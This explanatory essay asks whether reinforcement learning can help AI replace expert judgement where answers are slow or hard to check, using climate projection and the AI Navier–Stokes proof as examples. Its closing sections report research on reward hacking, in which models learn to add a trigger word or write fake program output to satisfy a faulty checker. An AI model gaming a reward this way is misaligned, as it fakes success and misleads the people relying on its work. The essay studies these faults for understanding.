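# Can AI Replace Human Judgement Where Answers Cannot Be Checked Automatically? Reinforcement Learning, Slow Feedback and Climate Prediction

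## The question and the background it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved fastest at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematical proofs and computer programs. Much expert work cannot be checked this way. For example, a climate scientist estimating how much rain will fall on a city in 2060 has to weigh records, simulations and physical arguments that do not fully agree. Researchers disagree about how much the methods behind the progress in mathematics will help with such work, and about whether AI could eventually replace the judgement of the people who do it.

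The Navier–Stokes equations give rise to both kinds of problem. They apply Newton's second law to fluids, and engineers and forecasters have long used them to design aircraft and predict the weather. For about 90 years mathematicians did not know whether a three-dimensional fluid that starts out moving smoothly can, under these equations, develop a singularity, meaning that its speed somewhere grows without bound within a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) answered it on 8 September by showing that a fluid at rest, stirred by a smooth outside force, can develop a singularity while its total energy stays finite. About 10,000 AI agents, which are language models that work on a task with tools and exchange messages, found the proof in 88 hours. Another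 model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every logical step. In November, Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had used AI heavily to prove that the same kind of singularity can form without any outside force, again with a version in Lean.

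A Lean check leaves people little to verify. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the one crucial task left to them is confirming that the statement in Lean is equivalent to the one mathematicians set out to prove. A proof can pass the check without anyone following its argument. Tao also lists an enormous proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which Alpöge generated with an internal AI model and which exists only in Lean. When it appeared, mathematicians had yet to work out its strategy.

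A projection of rainfall in 2060 relies on the same equations, but no comparable check exists for it. In *Headlines and inside stories*, the climate scientist Tapio Schneider (2026) gives the example of storm drains. Cities build them now and size them using projected rainfall, but the storms that would test them severely may be decades away. A climate projection also assumes a level of emissions, so even the weather of 2060 will only partly show whether it was right. The September proof does not help with this problem. Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) wrote that an answer in either direction would not radically change how people model weather or climate. The physical reason, according to Schneider, is that compressibility and molecular effects take over at very small scales in a real fluid, so no speed becomes infinite.

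### How developers train a language model

A language model is a program that, given some text, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, often billions of them, and training changes those numbers in response to a signal. Developers train a model in stages, and the signal differs between stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes one complete sequence of stages, for a family of models whose data and intermediate versions the Allen Institute for AI has published in full. The amounts below are for the version that reasons step by step before it answers.

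| Stage | Signal | Amount in Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The next token in existing text | Up to 5.9 trillion tokens |
| Instruction tuning | Example answers | About 2.3 million examples |
| Preference tuning | Which of two answers is better | 200,000 pairs |
| Reinforcement learning | A score for the model's own attempt | About 100,000 prompts |

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the time. Together with two short extensions, it took about 47 of the 56 days needed to train the larger Olmo 3 model. The model predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it. If it gave the actual token a probability *p*, the penalty is −log *p*, which is about 0.7 when *p* is one half and 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred. Training lowers the average penalty. The text supplies the right answer, so no person or program has to grade the predictions, and the method works for any subject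 with a literature, including climate science. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes the other techniques of modern AI as mostly ways of harnessing what pretraining produces.

A pretrained model continues text and does little else on command. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives a large pretrained model the opening words of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model names George W. Bush and then drifts into executive orders, plant breeders' rights and calendar facts, much as a scraped web page might. After further training, a model of the same size answers in two plain sentences. Part of the change comes from instruction tuning, in which developers apply the same penalty as in pretraining to a smaller collection of questions paired with good answers.

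The next stage trains the model on people's preferences. In the classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. The usual formula converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a person would prefer one answer to the other. Equal scores mean 50 per cent, and a lead of 2 means about 88 per cent. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which established this method in 2022, used a reward model trained on comparisons of answers to 33,000 prompts.

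The signal at this stage is a prediction of what people like. Lambert calls it a proxy at best. A reader comparing two rainfall projections, for example, may prefer the clearer or more confident one even when the other is closer to the truth. Often the preferences no longer come from people. For their reasoning model, Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred answer in each pair from a strong model and the rejected one from a much weaker model, then trained on the pairs directly, without a reward model.

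In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a checker takes the place of the reward model. The checker may compare the answer to a mathematics problem with a known solution, or run tests on a piece of code. If a model makes eight attempts at a problem and three are right, those three score 1 and the rest score 0, and training makes the model more likely to do what it did in the successful three. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes the goal as maximising the expected reward over the model's own outputs. Earlier stages of training fit the model to existing answers, whereas RLVR can lead it to methods that no text contained. However, *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes that this kind of training cannot reinforce an attempt that the model never makes. The ability to make useful attempts has to come from the earlier stages, above all pretraining.

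Developers have a practical reason to prefer checkers where they can get them, which is that they can avoid the errors of a reward model. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the team chose RLVR for its model, Mellum 2, because a program could unambiguously check the answer to every training prompt, whereas a reward model's errors might have overwhelmed the training signal. The share of computing power that goes into reinforcement learning has grown accordingly. Lambert puts it at about 5 per cent for DeepSeek R1, the Chinese model that made RLVR famous in January 2025, and reports that single experimental runs in 2026 can use 10,000 to 100,000 hours of processor time. Developers can also combine checkers with grader models, which are language models that score another model's answers. Olmo 3's last stage used both because some of its prompts were ordinary conversation.

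### What it would mean to replace judgement

Judgement means reaching a conclusion by weighing evidence and considerations without an agreed procedure for combining them. Two well-informed people can weigh the same evidence differently without either being able to show that the other made a mistake. Even the Navier–Stokes proof depended on judgement in this sense. OpenAI's researchers had agents working on all the open Millennium problems. When one group solved a related question about fluids without friction, the researchers decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target and moved agents to it from the other problems. Lean could not have scored that decision, or the mathematician Luis Martínez-Zoroa's earlier decision to turn away from the computer-assisted methods that dominated the field and develop others. The AI proof relied heavily on the methods he developed, according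 to Quanta Magazine.

Writers on AI also use "judgement" more loosely. *What Broke & Why* describes the payoff of RLVR as "judgment", meaning knowing when to search again, which path to commit to and when to stop. These choices can be subtle, but a model can improve at them by trial and error because a checker scores the answer they lead to. Training a model this way is harder when nothing can score the answer.

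A question can have a right answer even when no automatic checker exists for it. In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, Toner gives the example of whether a certain reaction will yield a certain substance, which has a definite answer that somebody must run an experiment to find. A task can also be easy to check without having a single right answer, such as writing a poem that obeys fixed constraints. Predicting rainfall in 2060 is like the chemistry question, except that finding the answer requires waiting decades instead of running an experiment.

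"Replace" is also a loose word, and people often switch between three meanings of it when they make claims about AI and expertise. In the simplest sense, a system replaces a person's judgement if its answers are as accurate as the person's. Anyone can test this for tomorrow's weather by comparing the forecasts with what happens, but nobody can yet check predictions of rainfall in 2060, whether they come from a system or a scientist.

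Replacing human judgement can also require giving people reason to rely on the answers. Two projections might turn out equally accurate in 2060 even if only one gave an engineer in 2026 grounds for trusting it. Highfield (2026) notes in *How Science Works* that people who build conventional simulations have a well-established procedure for deciding whether to trust them, called verification, validation and uncertainty quantification (VVUQ). Researchers have tried to give neural networks something like the error bars that scientists expect, but their methods work poorly on networks as large as today's. A technique that Peter Coveney and Wouter Edeling published in October 2026 estimates how uncertainty in a network's internal numbers affects some of its predictions, but this alone does not make the network trustworthy. Schneider holds that people who must act on a prediction before they can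 verify it must base their trust on a chain of reasoning they can audit.

A third meaning of replacing human judgement is taking over the decision. An engineer who accepts a rainfall projection still has to choose the size of the drain by weighing the cost of a larger pipe against the damage from a flood, and somebody has to be responsible for that choice. A city could hand the decision to a system with no record of accuracy, or leave it to engineers even when the system's projections were better than theirs. In mathematics the first two meanings almost always go together, because a Lean check that shows a proof is correct also gives everyone a reason to rely on it. Climate projections have no equivalent check, so evidence that an AI system is accurate on past data does not by itself establish whether people should rely on it for the future.

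### The argument for unequal gains

The argument for expecting less from AI in fields like climate projection is that reinforcement learning needs reliable feedback. Some fields cannot supply it, because experts dispute the methods or outcomes arrive too late. On this argument, those fields will gain less from AI than mathematics and programming will.

The first premise has support from people who build these systems. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) reports that training with checkers has produced strong reasoning in mathematics and code but cannot reach open-ended tasks, and that the preference methods developers use for those tasks give up the continuous exploration that makes reinforcement learning powerful. The paper proposes a method for closing this gap. Toner adds that when a person must grade every attempt, a model gets only as many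 attempts as its developer can pay graders for, and difficult work needs specialised graders, whereas the main limit when a program does the grading is computing power.

Toner also identifies two ways the conclusion could fail even if the premise is sound. Developers may find automatic ways to grade work in more fields, and practice on checkable tasks may improve performance on tasks that nobody can check. In 2025 she guessed that automatic grading would spread to only a small part of what people want from AI, but that the resulting skills would carry over well enough for modest, hand-made sets of examples to teach AI much of the rest.

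The argument also leaves out pretraining, which needs no checker and has recently been improving faster. OpenAI has published the average prediction penalty of its base models on a fixed sample of text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates from these figures that the penalty fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. If predicting text better also improves reasoning about what the text describes, fields without checkers could benefit too. But the sample came from OpenAI's own code, so the prediction of scientific writing may not have improved at the same rate.

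## What makes an answer checkable

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei calls this the asymmetry of verification. Solving a Sudoku puzzle means trying many candidates, but anyone can check a finished grid by looking for repeated digits. Engineers may spend years building a website like Instagram, but a layperson can quickly tell whether it works. Other tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, take about as much work to check as to do. Some answers are harder to check than to propose. Someone can quickly suggest that people eat only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether the diet is good for them takes years.

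A quick and accurate check lets a system succeed through repeated attempts. If each independent attempt has a probability *p* of being right, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. When *p* is small, this is roughly 1 − e^(−*pk*), the formula that *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives for a perfect checker. A system that is right once in a hundred attempts has about a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one right answer in 300 attempts. Without a checker, nobody knows which of the 300 answers is right. Wei describes Google's AlphaEvolve as a clever form of this guess-and-check. One problem it worked on was finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a fixed size.

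How much easier it is to check an answer than to find one varies with the kind of knowledge a task needs. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) had language models check one another's solutions. Relative to how well they solved the tasks, the models were better at checking Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than factual recall. To check who won a prize in 1931, a model needs essentially the same fact as it would to answer the question. The gap between checking and solving can also grow as a task gets harder. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) counted how often models used tools such as web search, and found this pattern in tasks that involve finding obscure information.

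Computer scientists study a mathematical version of the same idea. Problems in the class NP have solutions that a computer can check efficiently, and the P versus NP problem, which is still open, is whether a computer can always find those solutions efficiently too. In a longer version of his post, which NOTA6 (2026) reposted in *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉*, Wei extends his idea to physical tasks, such as finding the best catalyst for a reaction or the fastest shape for a car, provided that people build systems to measure many candidates quickly.

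### Two lists of conditions

Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He breaks verifiability into five conditions:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scalability: it is possible to check many solutions at the same time.
4. Low noise: the result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
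5. Continuous reward: the check can rank solutions as well as accept or reject them.

Continuous reward is the easiest of these to do without. A proof is either valid or invalid, but averaging the results over many problems gives a graded score.

In *Verifiability*, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy considers how far an AI system can practise a task. He requires the environment to be resettable, so that the system can start again; efficient, so that it can make many attempts; and rewardable, so that an automatic process can score each one. Wei's list partly covers efficiency and reward, but it doesn't include resetting. A negotiator cannot repeat a negotiation with a counterpart who has forgotten the first attempt, and a climate scientist cannot return the atmosphere to its state in 1950 and try different emissions. A simulator can be reset at will, but the value of practising in it depends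 on how accurately it represents the real world.

Karpathy's list does not require the score to be accurate, or people to agree on what it should measure. One of his examples of a verifiable target is the time people spend watching videos. A company can measure that exactly and still not know whether the viewers were glad they watched. Wei's conditions of objective truth and low noise rule out some scores of this kind, but "low noise" does not distinguish random errors from errors in a consistent direction. Averaging reduces random errors, but when the errors are consistent it only makes people more confident in the wrong result.

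The evidence for the law is weaker than its wording suggests. Wei points out that virtually all the popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years meet his first four conditions, and that AI has solved most benchmarks so far. He also says that benchmarks failing those conditions would have struggled to become popular. The popular benchmarks therefore include too few hard-to-check tasks to show how AI performs on them. *benchmarking real work* makes a similar criticism of measurements of time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. It argues that these measurements include too few tasks whose goal is unclear or whose success is hard to establish, although long software projects contain many.

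A task can also meet every condition and still show little progress because nobody has trained a model on it. In *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, Karpathy says that progress also depends on the attention developers give a task, the available data and the task's economic value. He suggests that GPT-4 may have improved at chess partly because its developers added more chess games to the training data.

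### Why a check may be missing

Neither list explains why a task fails its conditions. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares dividing tasks into "easy to verify" and "hard to verify" with dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens, since the second group contains many different kinds. A check may be missing because it is slow, expensive, dangerous or noisy, because experts dispute the standard, or because the answer depends on values. What people can do about a missing check depends on why it is missing.

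When a check is slow, people have to act before the answer arrives. Spending more money would not let anyone measure the rainfall of 2060 any sooner. Researchers can look for an early measurement that predicts the later outcome, or test a method on past cases whose outcomes were not used to develop it. They then have to show that the early measurement does predict the outcome, or that the past cases resemble the future ones. The importance of a research idea can also be slow to check. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* sets out a common argument that even peer review often fails to show how much an idea will matter, and that this becomes clear only with time.

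Some checks are expensive but could begin tomorrow if somebody paid for them. In Toner's example, somebody must run an experiment to identify the product of a chemical reaction. Similarly, writing a program may be fairly easy, but showing that it has no security flaws can require a full audit. Money and automation help with such checks, and so does a cheap test that eliminates most candidates before the expensive one. A reader commenting on *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* expects AI to take over tasks that are merely expensive to check much sooner than the other hard-to-check tasks. That seems likely, because a developer can decide that the results are worth the price. Money helps less when a check is dangerous. An engineer can learn how a reactor fails by making one fail, but will normally use a simulation or a small-scale experiment instead.

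When outcomes are noisy, a single outcome reveals little about the quality of an answer. If a forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain and the day stays dry, the forecast may still have been good. Over 100 independent days with the same forecast, chance would typically move the share of wet days by only about 5 percentage points, so a forecaster whose "70 per cent" days were wet half the time would stand out. Some questions do not allow such repetition. There is only one Earth, and if a city has a wetter decade than projected, the cause could be either a bad projection or ordinary variation.

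Disagreement about the standard is a different problem, because people do not know which measurement to repeat. Suppose seven of ten qualified experts accept an answer and three reject it. Any fixed verdict will contradict at least three of them. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* states more generally that no checker that gives each answer a fixed verdict can be perfectly accurate when people's verdicts on the same answer differ. A majority vote produces a usable score, but that score measures opinion. Faster computers do not help much. The experts need an argument or experiment that changes somebody's mind, or they need to agree on a test before they see its result.

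People can agree on all the facts and still disagree about values. Engineers who agree on the projected rainfall and the price of a storm drain may still disagree about how much flood risk to accept, and no measurement can settle that disagreement. People with the authority to decide for the city have to make that choice, though an AI system can help by working out what each option would cost and whom it would protect. Judgements of taste are similarly hard to check. Yang (2026), in *LLM’s Verification Problem*, excludes the beauty of a poem or a painting from the verification problem because people judge it by social norms and personal feeling.

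### Eight cases

These reasons often occur together, and most tasks combine something that people can check with something that they cannot.

| Case | What a check can settle | What it leaves open | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A formal proof | Whether every step follows | Whether the statement says what people meant, and whether it matters | Cost of expert reading; values |
| Code that passes its tests | Whether it behaves correctly in the tested cases | Security flaws, and needs that nobody wrote down | Cost |
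| A predicted protein structure | How closely it matches a laboratory measurement | How the protein behaves in a living cell | Cost |
| Tomorrow's weather | What happened, one day later | Whether a single stated probability was right | Noise |
| An aircraft design | Performance in simulations, wind tunnels and test flights | Rare failures over decades of service | Cost, danger, slowness |
| A climate projection | Whether the method reproduces past climate | Its accuracy in conditions that have not yet occurred | Slowness, noise, disputed standards |
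| A philosophical argument | Whether the conclusion follows from the premises | Whether the premises are true | Disputed standards |
| The choice of a research problem | Whether the chosen work succeeds | Whether another choice would have been better | Slowness, noise, values |

Weather forecasts and climate projections describe the same atmosphere, but weather forecasters can check their predictions against a new outcome every day. These daily checks have helped AI systems become good at forecasting weather. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues report that the systems' forecasts are increasingly well calibrated, meaning that events given a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. They add that a system used for climate must also respond credibly to outside influences such as greenhouse gases. Daily weather scores barely test this, since greenhouse gas levels hardly change from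 day to day.

Part of a philosophical argument can be checked like a mathematical proof. If someone writes the premises and the conclusion in a formal language, a proof checker can establish whether the conclusion follows. But philosophers usually disagree about the premises, or about whether the formal version has kept the meaning of a word such as "cause" or "harm".

People who choose a research problem see only the result of the option they chose. The Navier–Stokes proof shows that OpenAI's decision to concentrate its agents on that problem worked, but not what the same agents would have found on the other problems. Even a perfect record of past projects would lack the results of the options people didn't choose.

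### What a proof checker leaves open

A formal proof is close to ideal for checking. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives David Hilbert's roughly century-old definition of a proof as a sequence of statements, each of which is either an axiom or a statement *B* that follows from two earlier ones, *A* and "*A* implies *B*". Checking the steps takes patience but no insight. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that people generally leave this to computers because there are so many steps. Mathematicians do not write this way for each other, and Nesterov calls it a "convenient lie" that their published proofs meet Hilbert's standard. Somebody therefore has to translate the ordinary mathematics into Lean, and the check applies only to the translation.

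Small changes in translating a theorem into Lean can make it false or trivial. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the example of the theorem that a continuous function on a closed and bounded set of numbers reaches a maximum somewhere in that set. One plausible Lean version omits the condition that the set contains at least one point, which makes it false because a function on an empty set has no maximum. Another version reverses the order of "there is a point" and "for every point", so it states only that for every point there is some point where the function is at least as high. This is trivially true because both can be the same point. Current translation systems accept both versions along with the correct one.

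Benchmarks, the problem sets that developers use to measure AI, also contain errors like these. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) automatically searched about 10,000 Lean problems in 13 versions of five benchmarks and found 398 faults that a computer could confirm, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem or contradictory assumptions. The versions overlap, so this number is not an error rate. Some faults come from Lean's conventions. For example, 2 − 3 equals 0 in Lean's natural numbers, which can change the meaning of a formula that looks correct. According to *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), a model that proves an oversimplified version of a problem still gets full credit.

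Translation can also correct a mistake that a reader needed to see. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that turns students' written proofs into Lean. Experts judged that the system had misrepresented 22 of 117 incorrect steps, compared with 18 of 1,038 correct ones. In 12 cases a student had made a small error, such as multiplying matrices whose dimensions did not match. Lean would not accept the statement, so the system kept revising it until the error was gone, despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning.

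The Navier–Stokes proof had better protection than this. The Clay Institute's official problem offers four alternative statements, and OpenAI proved the two known as C and D. OpenAI took its Lean statement from a public collection that *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes, changing only technical details such as notation. The statement was already public before OpenAI had a proof, which made it harder to adjust the question to fit the answer. People with expertise in both Lean and the relevant mathematics also review every addition to the collection. In an earlier attempt, in January 2026, someone claimed a solution based on a different Lean version of the problem. Tomas Skrivan looked at that version, which he remembered as mostly AI-generated, and concluded that it was wrong (Zulip Chat Archive, 2026).

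Even when a theorem's statement and proof are both right, people can disagree about how much it matters. Quanta Magazine considers the Navier–Stokes result important because it is surprising that such simple laws can produce a singularity. Lean can check a proof but cannot measure how surprising the result is. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, holds that academic mathematics aims primarily at understanding rather than answers. On that view, a correct proof that nobody can follow falls well short of that aim. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, ask whether AI is about to "solve" mathematics, as many people say it has solved chess and Go. The comparison is imperfect because the rules of chess determine what counts as winning, whereas mathematicians also have to decide which questions deserve an answer.

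### How checkability changes

Tasks are checkable largely because of work that somebody did beforehand. A program can mark a competition problem only because somebody has supplied the answer key. Kim, in *Rethinking Verifiability*, calls the key privileged information, because the checker has it and the system solving the problem does not. Tests serve the same purpose for code. Each additional test covers another case, so software can become more checkable without ever becoming fully checkable.

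A new tool can also help people divide a large question into smaller ones. Kim notes that the parts of a problem may be easier to check than the whole. Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) describes how proof checkers let mathematicians split a problem, solve the pieces separately and put them back together, confident that every piece is correct. Without a proof checker, someone would have to read and trust each contribution.

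Even the faithfulness of a Lean statement has become partly checkable. *Formal Conjectures* adds simple statements with known answers, and a wrong result on one of these suggests that a definition is faulty. It also runs automated provers on the collection to try to both prove and disprove each conjecture. When people inspect the results, most reveal mistakes in the statement. Contributors have corrected 291 such mistakes. An expert still has to decide what the original mathematician meant, but these checks help identify which statements to review.

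Answers can also become harder to check. The Qwen Team (2026), which develops Alibaba's language models, reports in *The Verification Horizon* that AI agents now write complex software more easily than anyone can reliably check it. The team's audit of coding tasks found tests for features unrelated to the request, and tests that required a typing error in the output. The team judges that tests take few resources but cover only a small part of what users want, while expert review covers more but cannot keep up with the volume. Scientific publishing faces the same pressure. Monperrus observes that AI can generate a full paper in minutes, while each submission takes hours to review.

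Climate scientists are building new checks too. *The Equilibrium Response of Atmospheric Machine-Learning Models* (2025) examines what AI models of the atmosphere do when the sea surface is warmer by the same amount everywhere. Researchers can run this test without waiting decades for the oceans to warm. But the real sea surface does not warm uniformly, so they cannot get the correct answer from observations. They must compare the results with physical theory and conventional climate models, and would not notice a mistake that those models share.

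## Why reinforcement learning gains most from reliable feedback

A reliable check lets people pick the best of many attempts, and reinforcement learning also uses the check to improve the model that makes those attempts. How much the model improves depends on how often its attempts succeed, how many errors the scores contain, whether those errors are systematic, and how soon the scores arrive.

### One training step

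Many developers use a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, divide one step of it into four parts:

1. Sampling: the model writes several answers to the same prompt.
2. Scoring: a checker gives each answer a score.
3. Comparison: a program works out how far each score lies above or below the group's mean.
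4. Update: training makes the answers above the mean more likely and those below it less likely.

The comparison gives each answer a number called its advantage:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *m*) / (*s* + *ε*)

Here *r*ᵢ is the score of answer *i*, *m* is the mean score of the group, *s* is the standard deviation of the group's scores, and *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The update is then:

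Δ*θ* = *η* × (1/*G*) × Σᵢ *A*ᵢ ∇ log *π*(*y*ᵢ | *x*)

Here *θ* stands for all the model's adjustable numbers, and Δ*θ* is the change to them. *G* is the number of answers in the group, and *η* sets the step size. *π*(*y*ᵢ | *x*) is the probability that the model gives answer *y*ᵢ to prompt *x*, and ∇ log *π*(*y*ᵢ | *x*) is the direction of change in *θ* that raises that probability fastest. The update moves *θ* in that direction if the answer's advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. In practice, developers limit how far a single update can change any probability.

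If three of eight attempts are right, the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. Each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77. If only one of the eight is right, its advantage is about +2.65, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one.

The method compares each answer only with others in the same group, so a checker that scored every answer 0.2 too high would do no harm. The group's mean would also be 0.2 too high, and subtracting it would cancel the error. Errors matter only when they change how the answers in a group compare with one another.

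The score usually applies to a whole answer, which may run to thousands of tokens. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, explain that every token before the last then receives no reward of its own, so it is hard to tell which steps deserve credit. If a correct answer contains nine sound steps and one lucky guess, training reinforces all ten. These errors mostly average out over many scored attempts, because sound steps lead to right answers more often than guesses do, but longer answers require more attempts.

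### When few attempts succeed

If all the answers in a group get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at each problem and each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success. The chance that all eight fail is 0.99^8, or about 92 per cent, so only about 8 per cent of groups contain both successes and failures. At a success rate of 50 per cent, that share rises to more than 99 per cent. With 64 attempts per problem at the original 1 per cent success rate, about 47 per cent of groups would contain a success, but each group would take eight times as much computing power.

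The same thing happens when a task is too easy, because a model that succeeds 99 per cent of the time also gets mixed scores in only about 8 per cent of groups. One widely used variant of GRPO discards groups whose scores are all the same, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, but only after generating and scoring them.

Rad and colleagues calculate that a model trained with an idealised version of GRPO and a perfect checker would improve at a rate proportional to [*p*(1 − *p*)]^(3/2), where *p* is the model's success rate on a prompt. By this formula, a model improves about 127 times as fast at a success rate of 50 per cent as at 1 per cent. At a success rate of zero it never improves, so developers choose training problems that a model can already solve some of the time.

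In mathematics and programming, developers can usually train a model on easier problems until it is ready for hard ones. It's less clear what an easier version of projecting rainfall in 2060 would be, because daily weather forecasts barely test how a model handles greenhouse gases.

### Random errors

Automatic checkers make mistakes. Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of these mistakes and found that programs comparing a mathematical answer with a key mostly err by rejecting correct answers in an unexpected format, such as 0.5 instead of 1/2. In one audit, four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 54 and 95 per cent of answers that were mathematically equivalent to the key. Software tests more often err by accepting incorrect programs.

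Suppose that a checker scores right answers 1 and wrong answers 0, but flips its verdict at random with probability *e*. A right answer then scores 1 − *e* on average and a wrong answer scores *e*, so the average scores differ by 1 − 2*e* instead of by 1. The difference is 0.8 when *e* is 0.1, only 0.1 when *e* is 0.45, and 0 when *e* is 0.5, when the verdict doesn't depend on the answer.

The number of attempts needed grows faster than the signal shrinks. Averaging *n* scores reduces random variation by a factor of √*n*, so detecting a difference one tenth as large takes 100 times as many scores. The number needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2*e*)², where *e* is the error rate, so it is 1.6 times as large at *e* = 0.1 and 100 times as large at *e* = 0.45.

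These figures assume that about half the attempts are right. The same error rate does far more damage when successes are rare. If only 10 of 1,000 attempts are right and the checker is wrong 10 per cent of the time, it accepts 9 of the 10 right answers but also 99 of the 990 wrong ones, so only one in 12 of the attempts that training reinforces is right.

Rad and colleagues allow the two kinds of error to have different rates. In their analysis, whether the model improves depends on the share of right answers that the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. If this number is positive, the model eventually becomes as accurate as it would with a perfect checker, only more slowly. If it is zero, the model does not improve, and if it is negative, the model gets worse. They observed the same pattern when they trained a small model to write Python programs and added random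 errors to the scores.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* that a model could learn well despite many random errors in its test results. They trained Qwen3 8B, an open model from Alibaba, on short programming problems. With accurate tests, its average score on held-out problems rose from about 49 per cent to 89 per cent. When they reversed all the test results for a random 20 per cent of groups of answers, the final score was less than 1 percentage point lower. At 30 per cent the drop was about 2 points, and at 40 per cent and above it was substantial. Reversing results for individual answers did more harm because it distorted the comparison within a group. Doing this to a random 10 per cent of answers lowered the best score from 90.0 to 86.4 per cent, though this comparison rests on only two runs with errors.

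The theory is too optimistic in some respects. It describes training that continues for as long as necessary, but developers have limited budgets, and slower learning on a fixed budget produces a worse model. Some models are also more fragile than the theory predicts. Gupta and Joshi report that a Qwen model tolerated reversed rewards on 40 per cent of questions, while the performance of Meta's similarly sized Llama 3.1 8B collapsed at 30 per cent.

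A model can sometimes improve without correct scores. In a well-known 2025 result, researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its accuracy on a standard set of mathematics problems rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards helped models from other families little or made them worse. Because random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, Qwen's improvement must have come from something already in the model. According to Gupta and Joshi, researchers still disagree about the mechanism. One possibility is that Qwen had seen the test problems during pretraining. When shown the first 60 per cent of each problem, it could complete about 55 per cent of the problems, whereas Llama 3.1 8B could complete about 4 per cent.

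### Consistent errors

Suppose instead that a grader gives 0.8 to a confident but unsound answer and 0.6 to a careful, sound one, and that a model writes four of each. The mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so each unsound answer gets an advantage of +1 and each sound answer gets −1. Training makes confident, unsound answers more likely, so the next groups contain more of them, and eventually the model writes little else.

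A smaller bias would not necessarily be safer. If the scores were 0.71 and 0.69, the advantages would still be +1 and −1, because the formula divides by the standard deviation. Scoring more answers does not help either. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a grader's score as the sum of the answer's true quality, a bias and random noise. More training averages out the noise but not the bias, so it strengthens the error.

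In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of consistent errors in the checker. They trained models to do sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and added faults to an otherwise perfect checker. In one experiment the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the model learned to write what looked like a Python program, followed by an invented output. Its accuracy ended at 0.6 per cent, against 85.6 per cent with the accurate checker, according to Gupta and Joshi. When the word was "Certainly", the model mostly learned to put it at the start of a genuine attempt, and accuracy levelled off at about 64 per cent. Once every answer contained the word, every answer got full marks, so the model had nothing left to learn from.

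The checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes. In another experiment, Egashira and colleagues had the checker accept wrong answers that were close to the right number. When it accepted answers on both sides of that number, the model's accuracy stopped improving early. When it accepted them on only one side, the checker made fewer errors at the start, but the model ended up worse. The researchers suggest that the one-sided rule pushed the model towards consistently guessing too high or too low.

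Consistently rejecting right answers did less harm, provided the model could work around the fault. When the checker rejected every answer in English, the Qwen model learned to do the maths in Chinese and then improved almost as usual. A wrong rejection withholds a reward but doesn't reinforce a mistake, as a wrong acceptance does. However, a model could learn nothing about a topic if the checker rejected every answer on it.

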